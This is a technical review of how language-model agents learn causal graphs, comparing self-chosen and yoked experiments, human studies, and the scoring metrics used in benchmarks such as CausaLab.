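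Chen and colleagues tested a program that gets its evidence from simulated experiments instead of a model's answers. On their set of causal questions and decisions, a classical active-learning method that chose its own experiments scored 96%, about the same as the best language-model agent's 94%.

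## Does it matter whether the agent chooses the experiments itself?

Experimental results may contain more information about the causal graph than passive records do. If that is the only reason experiments help, an agent would learn just as much by reading about experiments that someone else chose. But choosing may itself help, because an agent that designs an experiment has to decide what it currently believes and what would prove it wrong.

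Researchers separate these explanations by giving one learner the results of experiments that another learner chose, called *yoked data*. People often learn less from yoked data than from choosing experiments themselves. GPT-4o, an older language model, also learned less this way, but there is little evidence about newer models.

In principle, it shouldn't matter who chose. Suppose an agent compares graphs by how well each one predicts a series of experiments and results. If graph G is true, the probability of each step in the series is:

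- chance of choosing this experiment after the earlier results × chance of this result if G is true

The agent choosing an experiment doesn't know which graph is true, so its chance of choosing that experiment is the same for every graph and cancels out when the graphs are compared. An agent that only reads the series of experiments and results should therefore reach the same conclusion as the agent that chose the experiments, if both started with the same beliefs. If the reader learns less, it isn't using all the information in the results.

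### CausaLab's ready-made experiments

In CausaLab's "Golden" control, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of interventions and results instead of letting it experiment. They chose interventions that leave few graphs in the interventional equivalence class.

With good ready-made interventions, accuracy rose from 48% to 90% for four variables and from 24% to 44% for six. But all-edge F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.728 for four variables and from 0.628 to 0.574 for six. Yang and colleagues conclude that such interventions act mostly like "stronger observations". In their view, the interventions help the agent fit the target equation but can't replace the "structural signal" from its own experiments.

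The accuracy gain with four variables is 21 more right answers out of 50, which is far too many to be chance. With six variables it is ten more, which is borderline. The drops in F1 are small, and Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. GPT-5-mini's scores in other conditions also make their conclusion doubtful:

| Evidence given to GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, 4 variables | All-edge F1, 4 variables | Accuracy, 6 variables | All-edge F1, 6 variables |
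|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only (12 or 20) | 72% | 0.626 | 14% | 0.272 |
| 2 records, then its own experiments | 48% | 0.793 | 24% | 0.628 |
| 3 or 5 records, then its own experiments | 66% | 0.726 | 26% | 0.428 |
| Ready-made "Golden" series | 90% | 0.728 | 44% | 0.574 |

The ready-made interventions seem to have given the model most of the structural information that its own experiments did. With six variables, its graph score was 0.574 with the ready-made series and 0.272 with 20 records alone. These scores should have been close if the series acted like observations.

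The scores for the model's own experiments also vary a lot. The drop of 0.065 with four variables comes from comparing the Golden series with runs that began with two records. In separate runs that began with three, GPT-5-mini chose its own experiments and scored 0.726, almost the same as the Golden score. With six variables, it scored far below the Golden runs when it started from five records instead of two. Extra records shouldn't make a graph worse, so gaps of 0.05 or 0.07 between conditions are weak evidence that choosing matters.

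Anyone who reads the record of a series of interventions has the same information from them as whoever ran them. In the example system, one experiment raised b by 1 and changed (A, B, C, Y) from (1, 2, 2, 18) to (1, 3, 3, 22). Another raised a by 1 instead and gave (2, 4, 4, 26). These results imply A→B and B→C regardless of who ran the experiments.

However, the reader must know which property each experiment changed. Without that label, the change to (1, 3, 3, 22) could also mean that someone raised c by 1 and that C affects B. The other result doesn't rule this out, because A could affect C, which then affects B. An agent that runs its own experiments knows what it changed, but CausaLab's format for collected data lists only the property values and the frequency. If the Golden series reached the agent in that format, it would have been much less informative about causal directions than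 Yang and colleagues intended, but still excellent for fitting the target equation, which matches the pattern they found.

GPT-5-mini may also have worked out more than it wrote down. With four variables it answered 90% of the episodes correctly, but its target-weight F1 was only 0.644. That score would have been at least 0.9 if every right answer had come with a fully correct equation, so in some episodes the model found the right frequency without writing down the right equation. It may have omitted arrows in the same way.

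The Golden control changes both who chooses the experiments and which experiments the agent sees, so it isn't a yoked comparison. A yoked version would take the experiments that one GPT-5-mini agent chose, label them, and give them to a fresh copy of the model one at a time. If the copy updated its hypothesis after each result, as the original agent did, any remaining difference in graph recovery would be due to who chose the experiments.

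### People who receive someone else's experiments

Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose their own examples of a category with yoked participants who saw the same sequence. They propose that choosing helps because people pick examples that test their own current guess, and those examples may be less useful to someone with a different guess. They call this a "hypothesis-dependent sampling bias".

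In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment with pictures of television antennas. Each antenna received one of two channels. In the simpler version, the channel depended on a single property, such as the antenna's size.

Suppose the channel changes at size 300, but a learner believes it changes at 250. She tests sizes 240 and 260, gets the same channel both times, and realizes her guess is wrong. A yoked learner who believes the channel changes at 350 sees the same two results, but they fit his guess. An ideal learner would keep every possible boundary in mind and rule out those between 240 and 260, but someone who considers only one guess at a time would learn nothing from results that fit it.

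MacDonald and Frank found that people who designed their own antennas were more accurate than people who saw randomly generated ones, by 0.73 standard deviations compared with 0.47 in the original study. Better examples could explain their advantage, but yoked learners, who saw the same antennas without designing them, also did worse than the active learners.

The order of learning mattered too. People who started with random examples and then chose their own improved more, and chose more informative examples, than people who did the reverse. CausaLab's results are similar in that agents recovered much better graphs when they had a few records before experimenting than when they had none.

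These studies concern categories. In causal learning, an intervention can distinguish graphs that observation can't, so even a learner who only reads the results should benefit. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003), adults learned causal structure better when they could intervene, as they did in a 2004 study by Lagnado and Sloman. But that improvement alone doesn't show whether people benefited from choosing the interventions or from the data the interventions produced.

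A recent experiment does include a yoked group. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects were "nexioms", meaning objects that could turn on a machine. Under the disjunctive rule, any one nexiom was enough, while under the conjunctive rule the machine needed all the nexioms at once. The conjunctive rule is harder to discover, because a machine that turns on with two objects might need both of them or only one.

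Active participants tested whatever combinations they liked. Yoked participants watched an active participant's tests and results. Members of a third group, the "passive proposers", came up with their own tests but received the outcomes of someone else's. Each group had 51 people working on the conjunctive rule:

| Group, conjunctive rule | Found exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
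|---|---|---|
| Active | 69% | 82% |
| Yoked | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

The active and yoked groups had the same evidence, so the 24-point difference in finding the objects supports the idea that choosing helps. The difference is about 12 people out of 51, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The proposers' results are harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the learner sees that test's outcome. But the proposers did little better than guessing on either question, and guessing would be right 17% of the time for picking two of the four objects and 50% for choosing between the two rules. If they didn't see which objects the other person had tested, they couldn't interpret the outcomes. If a proposer suggested objects 1 and 2 but the other person tested 2 and 4, learning only that the machine turned on would mislead even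 an ideal learner.

The quality of the evidence also matters, whoever collects it. Liquin and Gopnik gave adults the kind of evidence that children generate when they explore, and vice versa, and each group then learned like the other.

### Language models that receive someone else's experiments

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, applied the yoked design to GPT-4o. The model had to work out the rule inside three kinds of "black box":

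- **Programs** turned a list of numbers into an output, for example by returning its third element.
- **Formal languages** generated strings of letters according to a rule, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- **Equations** calculated which of two baskets of goods a consumer would prefer, using hidden weights for the goods.

In the observation-only condition, GPT-4o received up to 100 random examples. In the active condition, it started with 10 examples and then made up to 50 queries. It could request the output for an input of its choice, or predict an output and find out whether it was right.

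With observations alone, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 examples, while a program that used Bayesian updating kept improving. GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that it often failed to check its ideas against the data. When the program it had to identify returned the third element of a list, GPT-4o proposed that the program sorts the list and returns the third-smallest number. This contradicts one of the examples it was given, in which the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5. The third-smallest number in that list is 51.

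GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of black box when it could make queries. But the Bayesian program didn't consistently learn more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples. This suggests the queries helped mainly because they tested GPT-4o's own ideas, not because they were more informative for every learner.

The yoked condition supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o did worse when it was given the results of active queries than when it made the queries itself. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. GPT-4o's queries helped it about as much as random examples did, or slightly more.

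But besides choosing the queries, GPT-4o regularly wrote an analysis of the data so far in the active condition, and the yoked model received the data without that analysis. In Geng and colleagues' comparison of query strategies, letting GPT-4o analyse the data freely before making queries raised its score from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages, from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 34.8 to 38.0 on equations. Some of the yoked model's disadvantage may therefore come from not having that analysis. A fairer test would have the yoked model write its own analysis at the same points.

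Making queries didn't always help. Geng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a board game in which it had to discover how to win. For each query, it had to set up a board, propose a move and predict the result. These queries didn't improve its score. They suggest that constructing useful tests was too hard for the model.

These black boxes also differ from a causal graph in that each one calculates an output from an input, so the learner already knows the direction of influence. Choosing an input can test a hypothesis but, unlike an intervention in CausaLab, it can't reveal which variable is the cause. Geng and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to whether choosing experiments helps than to whether agents need interventional data to recover a graph.

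More recent models may lose less when someone else chooses the experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did well with the ready-made controlled contrasts in Liu and colleagues' tests, though it almost never ran such experiments itself. For that model, having good evidence mattered more than choosing it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that extended reasoning greatly improves how well models use evidence but only modestly improves how well they collect it. If that also holds for causal graphs, stronger reasoning should make ready-made experiments more useful.

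Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models on the nexiom task. The table shows how often each learner identified both the objects and the rule:

| Learner, choosing its own tests | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
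| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on the conjunctive rule, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults did (10.4 on average, against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasize that the models fell short of the top human performers on this rule, but they define those performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

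They also say that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". Their experiment can't show this, because every model chose its own tests. Measuring any gain from choosing would have required a yoked group of models, like the yoked group of people.

### Learning how to experiment by watching

An agent can also learn about experimentation through passive observation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate an expert that experimented on simulated systems. The network never ran an experiment during training.

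Each system had five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph every time. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and used what it had learned to choose the best intervention. During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, so the network couldn't succeed by reusing a causal relationship it had seen before.

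The network still got nearly the maximum reward. It ran the experiments, found that D affected E and used this to reach the goal. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E.

Passive training can teach an agent how to investigate a system, but in tests by Lampinen and colleagues, the agent still had to intervene during the test to get experimental results from that particular system. Networks that could only watch each system, in both training and testing, did much worse.

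The results don't show that the agent had to choose those experiments. The expert changed every variable once, in a fixed order from a random starting point, regardless of earlier results. Following this procedure didn't require a hypothesis, so the network's advantage over the networks that only observed probably came from having interventional data.

Lampinen and colleagues also object to treating second-hand experiments as observations, since the experimental data in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. The same objection applies to calling CausaLab's Golden series "stronger observations", because the series recorded what happened when someone changed the system, even though the agent received it passively.

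The network learned to experiment better when its training examples were more varied. Lampinen and colleagues originally allowed 1,277 different graph structures. When they allowed only 428, the network did less well on new causal relationships, and with 195 it did poorly.

Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiments, so they might learn such strategies from text. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a game. The player had to change one object at a time to discover whether color, shape or texture earned a reward. Chinchilla could apply this strategy when the rewarded feature had never earned a reward in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse in some cases when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as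 it found the answer. If texture was the feature held back for the test, those examples never showed the expert testing it, because the expert always tried color and shape first.

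## Does the graph score measure what the agent knows?

The graph score only partly measures what the agent knows, because it is based on the arrows the agent writes down. The agent may leave out an arrow out of caution, include one as a guess, or work out an equation without recording it. In CausaLab's intervention-only runs, where agents had experiments but no records, GPT-5.2-high answered every four-variable episode correctly with up to three experiments, yet its target-edge F1 was only 0.32.

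### Leaving an arrow out

Suppose the example system gains a fourth property, D, which has no causes and affects only Y. The target equation becomes Y = 10 + 3B + C + 2D, and the graph has five arrows: A→B, B→C, B→Y, C→Y and D→Y.

D has no connection to B or C, so B→Y←D and C→Y←D are both v-structures, and an agent with enough passive records could learn the directions of all three arrows into Y. It could also learn that A is connected to B, and B to C. But if the base values are Gaussian, the agent couldn't distinguish the chain A→B→C from the fork A←B→C or the reversed chain A←B←C, however many records it had.

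An agent that understood this perfectly would report three arrows and two undirected connections. CausaLab's format can't record undirected connections. An agent can enter "null" for an unknown coefficient, but it can only list an arrow or leave it out, so it has to drop each undirected connection or guess its direction.

Deb and colleagues accept undirected connections and compute three separate F1 scores. Skeleton F1 ignores direction, compelled F1 covers only the arrows whose direction passive data can reveal, and directed F1 covers every arrow. Directed F1 is the same calculation as CausaLab's all-edge F1.

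| Report | Skeleton F1 | Directed F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arrows into Y, with A–B and B–C undirected | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Three arrows into Y and nothing else | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Three arrows into Y, plus the chain (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three arrows into Y, plus the fork | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Three arrows into Y, plus the reversed chain | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2 |

The first two reports also get full marks for compelled arrows. Only the skeleton score distinguishes the agent that found the two connections from one that never looked for them. CausaLab has no skeleton score, and even with one, its format would turn the first report into the second.

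An agent that picks one of the three possible graphs at random scores better than either, averaging a directed F1 of 0.80 and an SHD of 1, although it knows no more than the agent that left the directions open. Guessing a direction can't worsen the SHD, because a reversed arrow adds one point, the same as a missing one. Deb and colleagues list "unresolved" as a separate kind of error, but it also adds one point. Evaluators who use these scores therefore reward agents for hiding uncertainty, even if they want agents to admit it.

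The wording of a prompt can change the score too. When Deb and colleagues gave models only correlations and spreads and asked them to withhold doubtful directions, the models scored 0 on directed F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 36% on the same three difficulty levels when it had the raw records and the ordinary prompt. The request to withhold directions probably explains the difference. Missing information is unlikely to, since for a linear Gaussian system, correlations and spreads contain essentially all the information about the graph that the raw records do. The 36% wasn't obviously the better result, because only 39% of the arrows Sonnet reported from raw records across the whole benchmark were correct.

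### What a graph drawn without data would score

The random graphs that Deb and colleagues used for comparison averaged a directed F1 of 23.6%. To make each one, they put the variables in a random order, chose a random number of arrows, and drew that many from earlier variables to later ones.

The expected score depends on the density of the true graph, which is the number of arrows divided by the number of pairs of variables. A graph with five variables and six arrows has ten pairs, so its density is 0.6. A random arrow then has a 0.6 chance of joining a connected pair and a 1/2 chance of pointing the right way, which makes precision 0.3 on average. The random graphs include half of all pairs on average and get half of the directions right, so their recall averages 1/4 whatever the density. Putting these averages into the formula for F1 gives:

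- F1 of a random graph ≈ 2 × (density/2) × (1/4) ÷ (density/2 + 1/4) = density ÷ (1 + 2 × density)

Deb and colleagues found this formula by fitting it to their results. At a density of 0.6 it gives 0.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 27%. The measured figure was about 24%, which is lower because the benchmark averages the F1 scores of separate graphs instead of computing one F1 score from the average precision and recall. Using sparser graphs, with density mostly capped at 0.33, lowered the overall random score to 16.9%.

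Ranking by F1 alone would place random graphs above the PC algorithm, which scored 13.6% from passive records, even though PC's output is far more useful. PC had a precision of 83% and a recall of 10%, while the random graphs had 35% and 25%. PC reported few arrows and was usually right about them, while the random graphs had more arrows, most of them false.

Precision can also be misleading. Averaged over the benchmark's difficulty levels, a random arrow has a 29% chance of being right. The published figure is 35%, which we get if we count a graph with no arrows as 100% precise. PC's 83% therefore probably includes some graphs in which it didn't direct any edges. An agent could get perfect precision by always submitting a blank graph, and only its recall of zero would show that the graphs were blank.

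CausaLab's average arrow counts are enough to estimate a similar baseline. Suppose someone reads the instructions, which rule out frequency as a cause, but ignores the data. They put the properties in a random order, put frequency last, and draw every possible arrow from earlier variables to later ones. Or they simply draw an arrow from every property to frequency. If the true arrows are spread evenly over the pairs, these graphs compare with GPT-5.2-high's as follows:

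| Report, six variables | Precision | Recall | All-edge F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high with 20 records | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | about 6.0 |
| Every possible arrow, random order | 0.39 | 0.67 | about 0.49 | about 9.1 |
| An arrow from every property to frequency | 0.59 | 0.33 | about 0.43 | about 7.9 |

The F1 score of 0.47 that accompanied 92% accuracy is roughly what a person could get without any data. With four variables, a graph with every possible arrow would score about 0.64, and GPT-5.2-high scored 0.648. But the model's graphs were very different from random ones, because every arrow it reported was true. F1 doesn't show this difference because it can give the same score to a short list of certain arrows and a long list of doubtful ones.

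GPT-5.2-high scored 0.79 with records and experiments, far above anything a graph made without data would get. GPT-5-mini scored 0.27 with 20 records, which is well below the baseline.

### Answers the written equation can't explain

Yang and colleagues describe the intervention-only regime as "weak on both axes", meaning accuracy and graph recovery, but GPT-5.2-high was accurate in it. It answered 98% to 100% of four-variable episodes correctly and 68% to 82% of six-variable ones, about the same as when it also had records. The description does fit GPT-5-mini, which answered 32% to 46% and 12% to 16% correctly, respectively.

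Many of GPT-5.2-high's correct answers could not have come from its written equations. With four variables and up to three experiments, it got all 50 answers right, but its target-weight F1, which scores the coefficients in the target equation, averaged 0.336. At that average, at most 16 of the 50 equations were fully correct, so in at least 34 episodes the model set the reactor correctly without stating a fully correct equation. A wrong equation might occasionally give an answer within the reactor's tolerance, but not in 34 of 50 episodes.

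Comparing these scores with those from the mixed regime suggests what went wrong. The table covers runs with up to 3 experiments on four variables and runs with up to 20 experiments on six variables. "Ratio" is the intervention-only score divided by the mixed score.

| GPT-5.2-high | 4 variables, experiments only | 4 variables, 3 records first | Ratio | 6 variables, experiments only | 6 variables, 5 records first | Ratio |
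|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 82% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Precision | 0.310 | 0.971 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.325 | 0.954 | 0.34 | 0.304 | 0.778 | 0.39 |
| Root F1 | 0.330 | 0.947 | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.767 | 0.41 |
| Target-edge F1 | 0.323 | 0.990 | 0.33 | 0.379 | 0.957 | 0.40 |
| Target-weight F1 | 0.336 | 0.970 | 0.35 | 0.385 | 0.959 | 0.40 |

Accuracy barely changed, while all the other scores fell by nearly the same factor. Poor understanding would be unlikely to lower them so evenly. In the observation-only runs, for instance, recall was low but precision was perfect. We would expect an even drop if about a third of the four-variable hypotheses and about 40% of the six-variable ones were as good as in the mixed regime, and the rest were blank or unreadable and so scored zero on everything.

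GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern. With four variables and up to three experiments, its five graph and equation scores were all 43% to 51% of their mixed-regime values. GPT-5.2-high fits the pattern less well in one condition, six variables with up to ten experiments, because its root score fell further than the other scores.

A hypothesis could have ended up blank or unreadable for several reasons, one of which is naming. The parser accepts only the environment's own variable names, but the instructions are inconsistent about them. The machine menu they describe lists "Temperature", while the example hypotheses use "temperatureC". An agent with prior records may have been able to copy the exact names from them, whereas an agent without records may have used the menu's names.

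Another possibility is that an agent solved the equation too late to record it as its hypothesis. The instructions tell agents to stop changing the hypothesis once they are operating the reactor. An agent that reached that stage with a blank hypothesis, and only then solved the equation from its data, would answer correctly but leave no hypothesis to score. It would have broken the rule about completing the equation first, but that rule is only an instruction in the prompt.

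An agent might also try to do without an equation by adjusting the experimental crystal until it matches the one in the reactor and then reading its frequency. CausaLab seems to prevent this, because the agent reads the reactor crystal's properties in the reactor's dialog, and opening that dialog locks the property manipulator.

The code release from Yang and colleagues includes a separate re-evaluation program that, according to the README, can score a saved run with or without calls to a language model. Several tables in the paper, including the one for the Golden control, are labeled "exact-context re-evaluation", but the tables with the intervention-only results are not. If the two groups of results were scored differently, some of the differences between them may come from the scoring rather than the agents.

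The root scores give a reason to suspect this. In the main comparison, all of GPT-5.2-high's three-variable graphs were perfect, with an all-edge F1 of 1.000 and an SHD of 0. A perfect graph identifies every variable without parents, so root F1 should also have been 1.000, but it was published as 0.740. With four variables and up to 12 experiments, the model had an all-edge F1 of 0.963 and a root F1 of 0.590 in the main comparison. In the runs that varied the number of records, its all-edge F1 was nearly the same (0.960), but its root F1 was 0.900. It is very unlikely that both sets of root scores were computed from the graphs in the same way.

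Different scoring could also explain why GPT-5-mini's six-variable graphs scored so much lower with five prior records (0.428) than with two (0.628). Only the second figure comes from a table labelled as re-evaluated.

Until someone counts the blank and unreadable hypotheses in the saved runs, the intervention-only graph scores are weak evidence both about what the agents had worked out and for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents need observations to narrow down the possibilities before experiments become useful. The observation-only result is more reliable. GPT-5.2-high's target-edge F1 was 1.00 in those runs, so the parser must have been reading its hypotheses, and the arrows between properties were absent from them.

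### Right causes without the evidence

An agent can also get a high structure score by naming the right causes without good evidence for them. Liu and colleagues compared six models on the same 15 systems and recorded how many candidate causes each model had settled by experiment. The two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the candidates, yet they named exactly the right parents in 13% and 33% of the systems.

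Luck alone is unlikely to explain the better of the two. With six candidate variables, for example, there are 64 possible sets of parents, and a model choosing among them at random would get five or more of 15 systems exactly right about twice in a million attempts. A model that guessed there were only a few parents would do better, but probably not well enough to explain the result.

More likely, the models learned something from passive records. Liu and colleagues' count of settled candidates ignores regression on such records, so the models may have had sound evidence that wasn't counted. Or they may have picked the variables most strongly correlated with the outcome, a rule that works in some graphs and fails in others. Neither the parent set nor the count is enough to tell these cases apart, so evaluators would have to look at what each model calculated from the records it obtained.

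The scoring also counts a missing submission as an empty set of parents, as if the model had concluded that nothing causes the outcome. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the score then combines failures to finish with mistakes about causes, much as it would with a blank hypothesis in CausaLab.

### Weighing arrows by their consequences

Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance counts the effects a graph gets wrong instead of its wrong arrows.

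For every ordered pair of variables, such as C and Y, the calculation uses the submitted graph only to look up the parents of the first variable. It then estimates the effect of the first variable on the second from unlimited passive data, adjusting for those parents by comparing cases where they have the same values. If the second variable is one of those parents, the estimated effect is zero. The pair counts as an error if the estimate differs from the true effect of an intervention.

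In the original example, the arrows are A→B, B→C, B→Y and C→Y, the Gaussian base values have variance 1, and the true effect of C on Y is 1. If the submitted graph includes B→C, the calculation adjusts for B and gets 1. If that arrow is missing, C appears to have no parents, so the calculation adjusts for nothing. Because B raises both C and Y, the estimate is then the covariance of C and Y divided by the variance of C, which is 21 ÷ 6 = 3.5.

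There are 12 ordered pairs in this system. Four different mistakes, each with an SHD of 1, produce very different numbers of wrong effects:

| Mistake | All-edge F1 | SHD | Wrong effects out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds A→Y | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out A→B | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves out B→C | 0.86 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverses A→B | 0.75 | 1 | 4 |

The extra arrow causes no error because it changes only the parents of Y. The graph now lists A, B and C as parents of Y, so the calculation sets Y's effect on each of them to zero, which is correct. The reversed arrow causes the most error. It makes B look like a cause of A, so the calculation adjusts for B when it estimates A's effect on Y and gets 0 instead of 8.

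The agent that reports only B→Y and C→Y omits two arrows, so its SHD is twice that of the graph with a single reversed arrow. Both graphs get four effects wrong.

This distance penalizes some missing edges lightly. If A→B is missing, the graph wrongly implies that changing A does nothing to B, C or Y. The distance counts none of these three claims as errors, because A has no parents in either graph and the passive data therefore show its effects correctly without adjustment. It counts only one error, for B's effect on A. The distance measures how well someone with plenty of data could use the graph to estimate effects, not whether the agent's own beliefs about those effects are right.

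For graphs with undirected connections, Peters and Bühlmann give a range of distances, from the best to the worst of the graphs that the connections allow. If an agent knows the arrows into Y but leaves A–B and B–C undirected, the possible graphs are the chain (no wrong effects), the fork (four) and the reversed chain (nine). The agent's distance is then 0 to 9, which shows its uncertainty. If it had instead guessed a single graph from the same evidence, it would get 0 for the chain and 9 for the reversed chain.

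## When does the missing graph matter, and which tests reveal it?

The missing arrows matter when an agent has to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Suppose an agent knows only the target equation, Y = 10 + 3B + C, and is looking at the object with A = 1, B = 4, C = 7 and Y = 29. To predict what happens if one base value rises by 1, it can only put the old values of the other variables into its equation:

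| Base value raised by 1 | New A, B, C, Y | True change in Y | Change predicted from the target equation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 6, 9, 37 | +8 | 0 |
| b | 1, 5, 8, 33 | +4 | +3 |
| c | 1, 4, 8, 30 | +1 | +1 |

If the agent has to make Y as large as possible by raising one base value by 1, it will choose b and reach 33, although raising a would have given 37. If it has to raise Y by exactly 12, it will raise b by 4 and overshoot the target by 4.

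The same agent still calculates 37 correctly if it can read B = 6 and C = 9 after a has risen. CausaLab's final task always gives the agent these readings, so the task can't distinguish an agent that could have forecast 37 from one that couldn't.

### Learning effects without the graph

An agent can also learn the effects of changes by trying them. If it has seen that raising a by 1 adds 8 to Y, it can choose a over b without the graph. The graph becomes useful when the agent considers a combination it has never tried. Suppose it also knows that forcing B from 4 to 5 adds 4 to Y. Adding the two effects gives +12 for doing both, but the true change is +4, because B no longer depends on A once it is forced. An agent that knows A affects Y only through B can work this out in advance.

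*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this idea on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, without language models. A planner used a learned model to predict the results of several actions, rejected any that looked unsafe, and chose among the rest. One model learned a graph and a separate equation for each variable, while three others learned to predict the next state without that structure. The safety score is 0 for a planner that uses the true system and 1 for a planner that predicts no change.

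For actions on one variable in the 10-variable systems, the structured model scored 0.25 and the best unstructured one 0.31, a difference that could be noise. For actions on two variables at once, which no model was trained on, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28, and the structured model was safer than each other model in at least 13 of 15 paired runs.

An earlier version of the same study reported that the structured model cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph, with no arrows, in every run. The task was supposed to show the value of causal structure, but it only tested whether models could handle action values outside their training range, so the model could outperform the Transformer without learning any causal structure.

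Madapathi also explains that an unstructured model is enough when the agent sees the whole state and no hidden factor influences both its actions and the outcome. The agent can then learn the effects of its actions from enough varied data. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that when there is such a factor, even a perfect predictor of the recorded data has an error under intervention that more records can't remove. In their simulation, the squared error of a predictor trained on observations rose from 0.043 to 16.3 as the hidden influence grew from nothing to full strength, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04.

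### Predictors that fail when the agent acts

GPT-5.2-high's target equation in CausaLab was correct but limited. An agent has a worse problem when its best predictor of the target isn't one of the target's causes.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. If the network can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the brake light is on. This rule fits the recordings well, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the view of the road, and drives better.

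They reproduced the problem in several simulated control tasks and Atari games by showing the network its previous action. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with the car's past positions and another without them:

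| Network | Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The network with better predictions drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because that network also predicted better on recordings it wasn't trained on.

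De Haan and colleagues fixed the problem with interventions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes for the expert's action, and they trained one network that could choose actions using any of these sets. They then compared the sets by consulting the expert in situations where the resulting policies disagreed, or by running the policies and measuring their rewards.

This search covers only the arrows into the target, which GPT-5.2-high had already identified from records. CausaLab's standard systems also can't produce a brake-light error, because frequency has no effects for an agent to mistake for causes. Causal confusion therefore shows why an agent needs the right parents, but not that it needs the arrows further upstream.

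### When success does imply structure

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the upstream causal arrows too.

In their setting, an agent sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone may first alter the system through *local interventions*, such as hard or shift interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. A *mixture* applies different interventions with different probabilities. The agent is told which intervention or mixture applies, but can't retrain. The main theorem is that, for almost all tasks meeting two conditions, the agent's best decisions under every mixture determine the causal graph over the payoff's ancestors and their joint probabilities.

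The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. The theorem covers variables with a finite number of values, but the example system illustrates the idea. Suppose objects have an average Y of 29, and an agent that can't see the object may accept or refuse a deal that pays Y − 31. It refuses, because it would lose 2 on average. If the agent learns that a will rise by 1 with probability p, its average payoff from accepting becomes −2 + 8p, so it should start accepting when p passes 0.25. If b might rise instead, the payoff is −2 + 4p and the switch comes at 0.5.

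An observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate the effects as 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 and 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If someone also forces B to its usual value, increasing the value of a no longer makes the deal worth accepting, so the observer can conclude that A affects Y only through B. With enough such choices, the observer can reconstruct the graph.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents with some *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets than a perfect one. The observer then recovers an approximate model that may be missing some weak arrows. When the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. They also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

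The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary tests:

- **The range of changes must be very wide.** The agent has to do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes has learned only part of the graph.
- **The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.** If one policy is best in every environment, good decisions reveal nothing about the environment.
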